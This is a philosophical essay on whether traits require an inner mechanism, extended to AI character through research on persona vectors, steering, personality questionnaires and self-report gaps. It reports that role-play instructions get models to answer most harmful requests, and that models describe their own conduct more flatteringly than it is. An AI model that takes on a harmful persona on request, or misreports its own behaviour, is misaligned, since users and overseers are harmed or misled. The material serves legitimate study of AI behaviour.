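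Alston still thought inner causes mattered. Even a very sociable person turns down some invitations, so something other than her sociability must explain why she accepts one and refuses another. He thought the most basic description of someone's personality would be about their desires and beliefs, which explain the regularities we call traits. On his view, the domineering man really is domineering, and his motives explain why. This is a reason to look for mechanisms, but the trait is still real if they turn out to be mixed.

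The motives in his example are also psychological. Someone could know which desires and beliefs underlie a trait without knowing how nerve cells produce them. The claim is much easier to accept if "mechanism" in step 2 includes desires and beliefs than if it means a brain circuit.

### Two people with matching dispositions

Suppose Ana and another bookkeeper, Ben, behave alike in every ordinary situation. Both file promptly whether or not there is a deadline, even when they are tired or nobody will ever know. They also feel equally satisfied when the work is done. But the causes in their brains differ. Unfinished work keeps returning to Ana's attention until she deals with it. Ben is unusually motivated by distant rewards, so a good reference next year matters to him almost as much as lunch today.

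Most of us would call both of them conscientious, just as we call the glass and the eggshell fragile. The shared-basis version implies that at least one of them isn't conscientious, which seems a good reason to reject it as an account of what trait words mean. McCrae and Costa would presumably agree, since they allowed that even Martians might share our traits.

A defender could reply that scientists often divide what ordinary language groups together. Doctors distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes because their causes and treatments differ, although both raise blood sugar. Psychologists might one day separate Ana's kind of conscientiousness from Ben's for similar reasons. But both kinds of diabetes are real, and patients had them before doctors could tell them apart. Discovering two causes of conscientiousness would give us a finer classification, but our earlier descriptions of Ana and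 Ben would still be true.

Ana and Ben can't match perfectly, though. A drug that weakens the effect of distant rewards might make Ben careless and leave Ana as careful as before. If the conditions include every possible drug and injury, people with different mechanisms will nearly always behave differently in at least one of them. The case is possible only if the match is limited to ordinary life.

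That limit is reasonable. Vinegar dissolves an eggshell but not a wine glass, and this has no bearing on whether either is fragile. Alston likewise thought that a sensible test of a trait covers normal situations and people in a normal state. The drug would show that Ana and Ben differ in some way, but not that either lacks conscientiousness.

The case fits less well with Armstrong's view that the trait is its basis. If conscientiousness is Ana's tendency to return to unfinished work, Ben doesn't have it. Armstrong could say that "conscientiousness" refers to one property in her and another in him. But then what they share is having some property that produces careful work, which is close to what Prior, Pargetter and Jackson proposed.

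### The actor who never leaves the role

The matched pair suggests that mechanisms hardly matter, but the case of a lifelong actor suggests the opposite. Suppose a man called Carl decides at 25 to play a conscientious bookkeeper, and plays the part at work, at home and alone until he dies. His record looks exactly like Ana's. Intuitively, he only seemed conscientious, because the wrong mechanism was producing his behaviour.

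Philosophers of dispositions discuss a similar problem. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a nearby man who hates styrofoam comes and tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile. Lewis's solution was that a fragile thing must break through a direct and standard process, and the man's intervention isn't one. Perhaps Carl's careful acts also come about through the wrong kind of process.

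But the two cases differ, because the man who hates styrofoam is outside the dish, whereas Carl's plan is in his own mind. Carl's careful acts therefore have an inner basis, and even a unified one, since a single intention produces them all. The table shows what each version of step 2 implies about the two cases.

| Version of step 2 | Ana and Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Some basis | Both can be conscientious | Can be conscientious |
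| Unified basis | Both can be, since each has one main cause | Can be, since one plan produces all the acts |
| Shared basis | At most one of them is | Isn't, if Ana is |

No version separates Carl from both Ana and Ben. The two weaker versions count him as conscientious, and the one that can exclude him also excludes Ana, Ben or both. A defender of step 2 could try to specify the right kinds of basis, so that Ana's and Ben's qualify and Carl's doesn't. But it is hard to see how to specify them without first deciding, on other grounds, who is conscientious.

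It is more helpful to ask what Carl would do. If he would stop when the money ran out, or when he was sure that no one could find out, his dispositions differ from Ana's. His long record hid the difference only because those conditions never arose. A common reason for distrusting people who seem to be acting is what they would do in such conditions.

If instead nothing in ordinary life would make Carl stop acting the part, he has to remember every deadline, check his figures when he is tired and turn down distractions for 40 years. It then becomes hard to say what he is only pretending to do, and at some point he is conscientious, even though his reason for being so is unusual.

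The case changes if Carl plays an anxious man. He could cancel trips and rehearse disasters aloud for decades while feeling perfectly calm. He would then lack neuroticism, which includes how a person feels as well as how he acts. Alston allows for this, because the responses that make up a trait can be private, such as dwelling on one's own thoughts. So Carl can match an anxious person in everything other people could observe and still differ in his dispositions to feel. This is a reason to look beyond outward behaviour, but we would be looking for worry, which we could recognise without knowing its mechanism.

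### Traits before mechanisms

Another objection to step 2 is historical. People described one another as timid or generous for thousands of years before anyone knew what nerve cells did, and psychologists later measured traits and predicted behaviour from them without an agreed theory of their causes. For centuries, European doctors correctly described many patients as gloomy, even though they wrongly blamed this temperament on too much black bile.

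This shows that we can be right about a trait without knowing its mechanism, but not that we could be right if there were no mechanism. People could tell that some metals rust and others don't long before they understood oxygen, but reactions with oxygen still caused the rust. A defender of step 2 can say the same about traits, because step 2 is about what makes us right, not what we know.

But the defender should then be able to say what discovery would prove us wrong. Suppose researchers found that extraversion has 40 unrelated causes in the brain. Psychologists might stop using it in their theories, as Alston would recommend, but they would have little reason to tell a lifelong party-goer that she had never been extraverted. If researchers instead found that extraverts differ from introverts only in where they live, and that anyone who moved house would change at once, realism would be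 seriously weakened, because there would be nothing lasting in the person for the word to describe. Our belief in traits seems to depend on their having some inner basis, and much less on whether that basis is unified or shared.

Biology might also be evidence for a trait without being what the trait consists in. Rings are good evidence of a tree's age, but its age doesn't consist in having rings, since a tropical tree without clear rings can be just as old. Similarly, the resemblance between identical twins suggests that trait scores reflect something more lasting than a mood. This resemblance would still be useful evidence if the trait consisted only in dispositions to think, feel and act.

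Armstrong could fairly object that a mechanism isn't like a tree ring, because rings don't make a tree old, whereas the state of Ana's brain does make her careful. But the brain state that produces her carefulness is still distinct from it, just as yeast is distinct from the rising of bread, which baking powder can also cause.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's account fits these points best if we drop their claim that dispositions cause nothing. On this account, being conscientious means having some property or other that produces conscientious behaviour in the right range of conditions. Biology supplies that property, so it is more than a sign of the trait, but no particular biology is necessary. Step 2 is true of human beings in this sense, which is much weaker than what people usually mean when they say that traits are "grounded in the brain".

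### What a common biology adds

There is a better argument for giving mechanisms a larger role. When we predict how Ana will behave in a situation she has never faced, her own record isn't enough, so we also rely on what we know about other people.

Suppose Ana's new manager has known 100 bookkeepers who were careful under supervision, and 80 of them stayed careful when the supervision ended. He therefore gives Ana about an 80% chance of staying careful too. This is sensible only if she resembles the others in whatever kept most of them careful. He has never checked that and probably never thought about it. He assumes it because she is human, with a brain that developed and works much like theirs.

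The assumption fails, for example, when someone sees a chimpanzee bare its teeth and expects it to be friendly because people who show their teeth that way usually are. In chimpanzees, the expression often signals submission or fear. The observer has wrongly assumed that a correlation found in humans also holds in chimpanzees.

A shared biology can therefore justify predictions even when nobody mentions it. This partly answers the historical objection. People successfully predicted one another's behaviour before they knew of any mechanism, but they had much the same biology as the people whose behaviour they predicted.

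However, the defence doesn't bring back the shared-basis version, because the 80 bookkeepers may have stayed careful for different reasons, some like Ana's and some like Ben's. The manager needs Ana to come from the same mixed population, in which people who are careful under supervision are usually careful without it, but he doesn't need everyone's carefulness to have the same cause.

It also concerns when we may predict behaviour, which is a separate question from who has a trait. If Ana turned out to be a Martian with an unfamiliar nervous system, she would be just as careful, but the manager could no longer rely on his 80%. He would have to observe her without supervision, under stress, and so on, until he could base his predictions on her own record instead of other people's.

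No record covers everything, though, and knowledge of the mechanism is most valuable for what the record leaves out. People who had known Phineas Gage for years had plenty of evidence about his character, but it became a poor guide after his accident. They learned this by watching what he did afterwards, whereas a doctor who understood the injured part of his brain could have warned them before he did anything out of character.

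## What follows for the character of AI systems

The third step of the argument applies the same standard to AI systems as to people, and its effect depends on how strict that standard is. A human trait needs some inner basis, which may differ from person to person. A chatbot that is reliably cautious easily meets this standard, because something inside it must be producing the caution. A stricter standard that required a human kind of mechanism would exclude every chatbot, but it would also raise doubts about Ben, the bookkeeper whose carefulness has a different cause from Ana's.

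The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks it is more useful to ask whether a chatbot converses for a reason, as we do, than whether it just produces text mechanically. In *What are large language models doing* (2024), he points out that neural mechanisms produce our own words too.

Even if people and chatbots have to meet the same standard, it may take different evidence to show that each does. A person's answers to a personality questionnaire are a fair guide to how her friends see her, but researchers have to find out whether a chatbot's answers are a guide to anything.

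### How a language model gets its character

Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model comes to have a character. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a huge collection of text well. That text includes the words of nurses, pirates and internet trolls, so the model can continue a conversation in the style of any of them.

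In post-training, developers train the model to play one character, a helpful "Assistant". They use sample conversations, rewards based on people's preferences and sometimes a written description of the character they want. Whoever deploys the model can then change the character without changing the weights, by using a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

Heritability has no direct counterpart in AI systems. Models have no genes, so researchers can't do twin studies on them. Comparing two copies of a model is more like testing one person twice, because the copies have the same weights. Models built from the same pretrained model may resemble one another, but developers choose how each one differs. The lack of a heritability estimate doesn't count against AI character, though, because twin studies are only indirect evidence that something lasting lies behind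 human traits.

Language models offer more direct evidence. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can record the internal states during a conversation, change one of them and run the conversation again, while personality psychologists can't do anything like this with people.

### Three criteria and three models

Suppose a firm uses a language model to check its invoices. The model checks every figure twice and reports its own mistakes. There are at least three views of what would make it a careful system:

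- On the **purely dispositional criterion**, it is careful if it would behave carefully across a suitable range of conditions.
- On the **inner-basis criterion**, something stable inside it must also produce that behaviour.
- On the **same-basis criterion**, the basis must be of the same kind as in some standard case, which might be a careful person or an earlier model.

The firm could get the same conduct in three ways. It could give an ordinary model a system prompt describing a meticulous bookkeeper, or train a model to be careful without one. Later, it could replace the trained model with a successor that behaves the same way but works differently inside. The trained model is the table's standard case for the same-basis criterion.

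| Criterion | Prompted model | Trained model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely dispositional | Careful while the prompt is there | Careful | Careful, with the same character |
| Inner basis | Careful if the prompt counts as part of the system | Careful | Careful, with the same character if any stable basis will do |
| Same basis | Depends on whether prompting and training produce carefulness in the same way | Careful by definition | Has a different character |

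If a careful person were the standard case, each of the three would count as careful only if its carefulness arose in much the same way as hers.

The prompted model is the hardest to classify. Its carefulness disappears when someone deletes the prompt, much as Ana's punctuality would disappear if it depended on her husband's reminders. But the prompt isn't obviously outside the system. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes in the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we interact with a "virtual" entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. The prompt would plausibly belong to that entity while it remained in the conversation, even though the underlying model had no such character.

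*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends the term "role play" because it lets people describe a chatbot in familiar psychological terms without assuming that it has human characteristics. That caution is sensible, but playing a part doesn't rule out having the trait, as the case of Carl, the lifelong actor, showed. The important question for the firm is when its model would stop being careful.

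### What questionnaires measure

Most research on the personality of language models has used questionnaires written for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items. They tested each model 1,250 times, combining 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions. One biography described someone who liked mushroom ravioli and worked in an animal shelter, and the researchers told the model to answer in a way that matched the description.

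In models with only pretraining, a biography that led to high extraversion on one questionnaire didn't do so on the other, though it should have. Scores from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.00 on average for the largest Llama 2 model, 0.82 for its chat-trained version, and 0.90 for GPT-4o. The researchers could also set a trait to one of nine levels by putting phrases such as "extremely talkative" in the prompt, and the larger chat models' scores closely followed the level set.

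The study's main limitation is its design, though the models are also old now. The scores varied because the biographies and wordings varied, so the study shows that a model can play a described person consistently, but not that the model has a character of its own when nobody supplies a biography.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested models without biographies. They compared 56 chat models with 20,993 people on the same 300 items, about half of which indicate a low level of the trait. For instance, "I worry about things" indicates high neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism. They represented each answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, as:

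x_ij = 3 + k_j(θ_i − 3) + b_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is respondent i's answer to item j, θ_i is the respondent's level on the trait, and k_j is 1 for items about worry and −1 for items about calm. The bias b_i is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item describes, and e_ij is random error.

A worrier with θ = 4 and no bias averages 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm ones. A respondent with a typical θ of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. On the worry items alone, the two would look equally neurotic.

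People who scored high on the worry items tended to score low on the calm items, with a correlation of −0.82. Models that scored high on the worry items tended to score high on the calm items too, with a correlation of +0.68. The share of systematic variation due to bias is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the Big Five, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items.

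The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias than the open ones but more than people typically do. Meyer and colleagues don't conclude that models have no dispositions. Many items, such as one about liking parties, make little sense for a chatbot, and a better test might find differences these questionnaires miss. But the results are a good reason to distrust charts that rank chatbots by neuroticism.

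### Self-descriptions and conduct

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 chat models behave as their questionnaire scores suggest, using tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether it switched sides. Other tasks measured risk-taking, stereotyping and honesty about uncertainty.

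Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Han and colleagues also prompted models to be agreeable and tested whether the models' scores predicted the presence of the prompt. Self-rated agreeableness clearly did, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 across three styles of prompt, where 0 would mean no predictive value. For sycophancy, the coefficients ranged only from −0.05 to 0.32. So the prompt had a large effect on how models described themselves but little effect on whether they gave in to the user.

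This was a demanding test, because broad traits don't predict single acts well in people either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, notes that such correlations rarely exceed 0.20 in humans. The group therefore also asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing, but the stated intentions predicted behaviour on three tasks with an average correlation of 0.40, about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour.

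The link mostly disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, and only two of the 11 models kept a clear positive link across all the tasks. In the shared conversation, a model may have behaved consistently with its answers because those answers were still in the text it was continuing.

These correlations compare each model with itself under different random settings and system prompts. They don't show whether one model is generally more sycophantic than another.

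*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models with one another. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The study also collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three language models rated all of them.

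The models' answers to the questionnaire were very consistent but correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. In the 2025 Estonian family study, people's self-reports correlated at 0.49 with ratings by someone who knew them. Llama 4 Maverick's answers made it look slightly less guarded than the average model, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average for guardedness. Only wordiness showed much agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, and that figure is uncertain because it is based on just 25 models.

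The human and AI raters agreed with each other much better, at 0.51 on average and 0.63 for guardedness. Models therefore seem to differ in how cautiously they behave, although their self-descriptions are a poor guide to those differences. This supports the purely dispositional criterion in one respect, since observers can find differences in behavior without a questionnaire or a theory of mechanisms.

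Asking a model to forecast its own conduct doesn't help much either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as lie under pressure, in nine sets of tests. Asking about capable AI agents in general produced equally good predictions. Asking about the model itself reliably made the forecasts more flattering.

The 52% is the most important result for the argument about human and AI character. Knowledge of agreeable people helps us predict how a stranger who seems agreeable will behave, but Han and colleagues' results give little support for making the same predictions about a model that describes itself as agreeable.

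### Finding and changing traits inside a model

At each step, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find a "persona vector", a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the method. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait, prompt it to show the opposite, and discard replies that fail to do so. They then subtract one set of average activations from the other:

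v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with the opposite)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average activation is (5, 6) for rude replies and (2, 2) for polite ones, then v is the difference, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so one unit in the rude direction is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 6) has a reading of 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8 in that direction, and one of (2, 2) has a reading of 2.8. Researchers can use such readings to monitor the trait. To make the model ruder, they "steer" it by adding a multiple of this unit to its activations while it writes. For example, adding ten units means adding (6, 8).

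Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four such directions (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining, though humour developed much later than evil. Directions from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B. The researchers infer that post-training mostly strengthens or suppresses characters that the model can already represent.

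These experiments come closer to testing the causal reading of traits than anything psychologists can do with conscientiousness, because a researcher can change one internal state and see whether the varied acts grouped under a trait word all change together. The results so far are mixed. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, but the change in carelessness was only 18% as large as the change in nervousness. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model's words and its moves in strategic games could diverge under steering, and steering towards altruism did not simply have the opposite effects of steering away from it. If one setting controlled everything we call altruism, turning it up and down should have had opposite effects.

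Like the paroxetine trial, steering can also mislead us about causes. Adding a rudeness direction to a model's activations can make the model rude, but this doesn't show that the same direction explains its rudeness when it isn't steered. Measuring activity along that direction during ordinary conversations provides some of the missing evidence.

### The default Assistant

Lu and colleagues recorded activations from three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with up to 1,200 replies for each role. The activations varied most along a dimension that ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant lay close to the consultant end. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the default activations and the average for the other roles.

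Steering along this axis had the expected effects. When the researchers moved Qwen slightly away from the Assistant, it claimed in one reply to be an economist born in São Paulo. Moving models towards the Assistant made them less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with instructions to play a harmful character. Without steering, models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of the requests with these instructions and 0.5% to 4.5% of the same requests without them.

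The models also drifted away from the Assistant without any such trick. They stayed close to it in simulated conversations about coding but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were self-aware. The content of the latest message predicted much of a model's position on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its default character.

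The researchers could keep a model closer to the Assistant persona by setting a minimum reading on the axis. If the minimum were 4 and the reading fell to 2.8, their program would add 1.2 units in the Assistant direction. In Qwen and Llama, this limit reduced harmful replies to the role-play requests by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of other abilities.

The inner-basis criterion requires a trait such as carefulness to have a lasting basis inside the system. Activations change from one token to the next, so no particular activation could be that basis, but the weights and the way they turn conversations into activations do last. They are a reasonable counterpart to a brain that makes someone anxious in some situations and not in others, so a model can have a stable basis for behaviour that varies a lot with context.

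Even the same-basis criterion, the strictest of the three, may also group the firm's prompted model with its trained model. Researchers find persona vectors by prompting, and *Persona Vectors in Games* reports that ordinary prompts shift a model along these vectors. Post-training seems to act on some of the same vectors. If so, the two models may be careful for partly the same reason.

A successor model is harder to assess. Across Lu and colleagues' three models, from different developers, the 275 roles fell in a very similar order along the main dimension (correlations above 0.92), but smaller dimensions differed more. A similar order doesn't prove a similar mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce similar orders. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which maps how traits respond to steering, leaves open whether the same pattern would hold in another model or after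 further training. Outside researchers also can't run these tests on most of the leading commercial models, because they have no access to the models' activations.

### The case for dispositions alone

Some philosophers would say that looking for mechanisms is the wrong approach. Eric Schwitzgebel has long argued that believing something means having, more or less, the right pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. On similar, interpretive views, a system has a belief or desire if treating it as having one explains its behaviour well. Chalmers uses a cautious version of this vocabulary when he calls chatbots "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

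Others also look for an internal basis. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both a model's dispositions to act and whether it has internal representations of the world. The paper is about beliefs and desires rather than personality traits, but its approach is close to the inner-basis criterion.

The character might also belong to the text and not to the model. A novel can describe a careful bookkeeper without being careful itself. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that language models only transmit information, as printing presses do. They defend it against the objection that models write new sentences, since new text might still inherit its meaning from human writing, but then raise a separate difficulty for it. Wherever the meaning of its text comes from, the invoice model does more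 than contain descriptions of carefulness, because it finds errors in invoices that nobody had written about before.

The best argument for the purely dispositional criterion is that a difference in mechanism matters only if it would show in some possible behaviour. Suppose the firm's old model and its successor would respond identically to every invoice, trick and emergency. Nobody could gain or lose by having one instead of the other, so it would be odd to insist that only the old one was careful.

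The classic counterexample comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. Such a machine could have all the right dispositions, yet most people feel that it doesn't understand anything. But no one could build it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The example may show that intelligence requires more than dispositions, but it is much weaker evidence that carefulness does in systems that could exist.

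Feelings are a better reason for doubt, because they are part of neuroticism. Anxious text doesn't show that a model feels anxious, and none of these experiments tested for feelings. On Schwitzgebel's view, a model without feelings would lack some of the dispositions that make up neuroticism, however well its words matched an anxious person's. The purely dispositional criterion therefore works best for traits that mostly concern conduct, such as caution or thoroughness.

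### Untested conditions

No one can come close to testing every possible behaviour of an AI model. Suppose one does something reckless in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no problem. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, it will be reckless in about 100 of them, even though its disposition hasn't changed since the test.

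If "disposition" covers such untested conditions, the last step of the argument fails as it stands. Stable dispositions can be enough for a character, at least where feelings aren't part of the trait. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that a good record isn't enough, because two systems can have the same record and different dispositions. The same is true of people, so this conclusion doesn't require a double standard.

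How much the mechanism matters then depends on which conditions we count. For Ana and Ben, it was reasonable to leave out drugs that would affect only one of them. We can likewise leave out edits to a model's activations when we ask whether the model is careful. But we can't leave out strange prompts, because any user can type one. Lu and colleagues' models almost never gave harmful replies to plain requests but usually did when told to play a harmful character. Two models could behave identically on plain requests and very differently when told to play such a character.

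A public chatbot meets a wider range of conditions than a bookkeeper does, so it is more useful to know the mechanism behind its behavior. Suppose a firm finds that its old bookkeeping model is careful because it compares each total with the original invoice, while the successor relies on whether a total looks typical. Both may pass the same thousand tests, but the firm can predict that the successor will miss a fraud in which every figure looks normal, and can test for this weakness before anyone exploits it.

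Knowing the mechanism also helps the firm decide how far to rely on its old tests. Ana's manager could learn about Ana from other bookkeepers because they all shared the same biology. The firm has a similar reason to trust its old results if the successor is a lightly retrained version of the same model and its activations respond to invoices in much the same way. If developers built the successor from scratch, the firm should repeat the tests, especially the unusual ones. That successor may still be just as careful, and it would then have the same character on the purely dispositional criterion.
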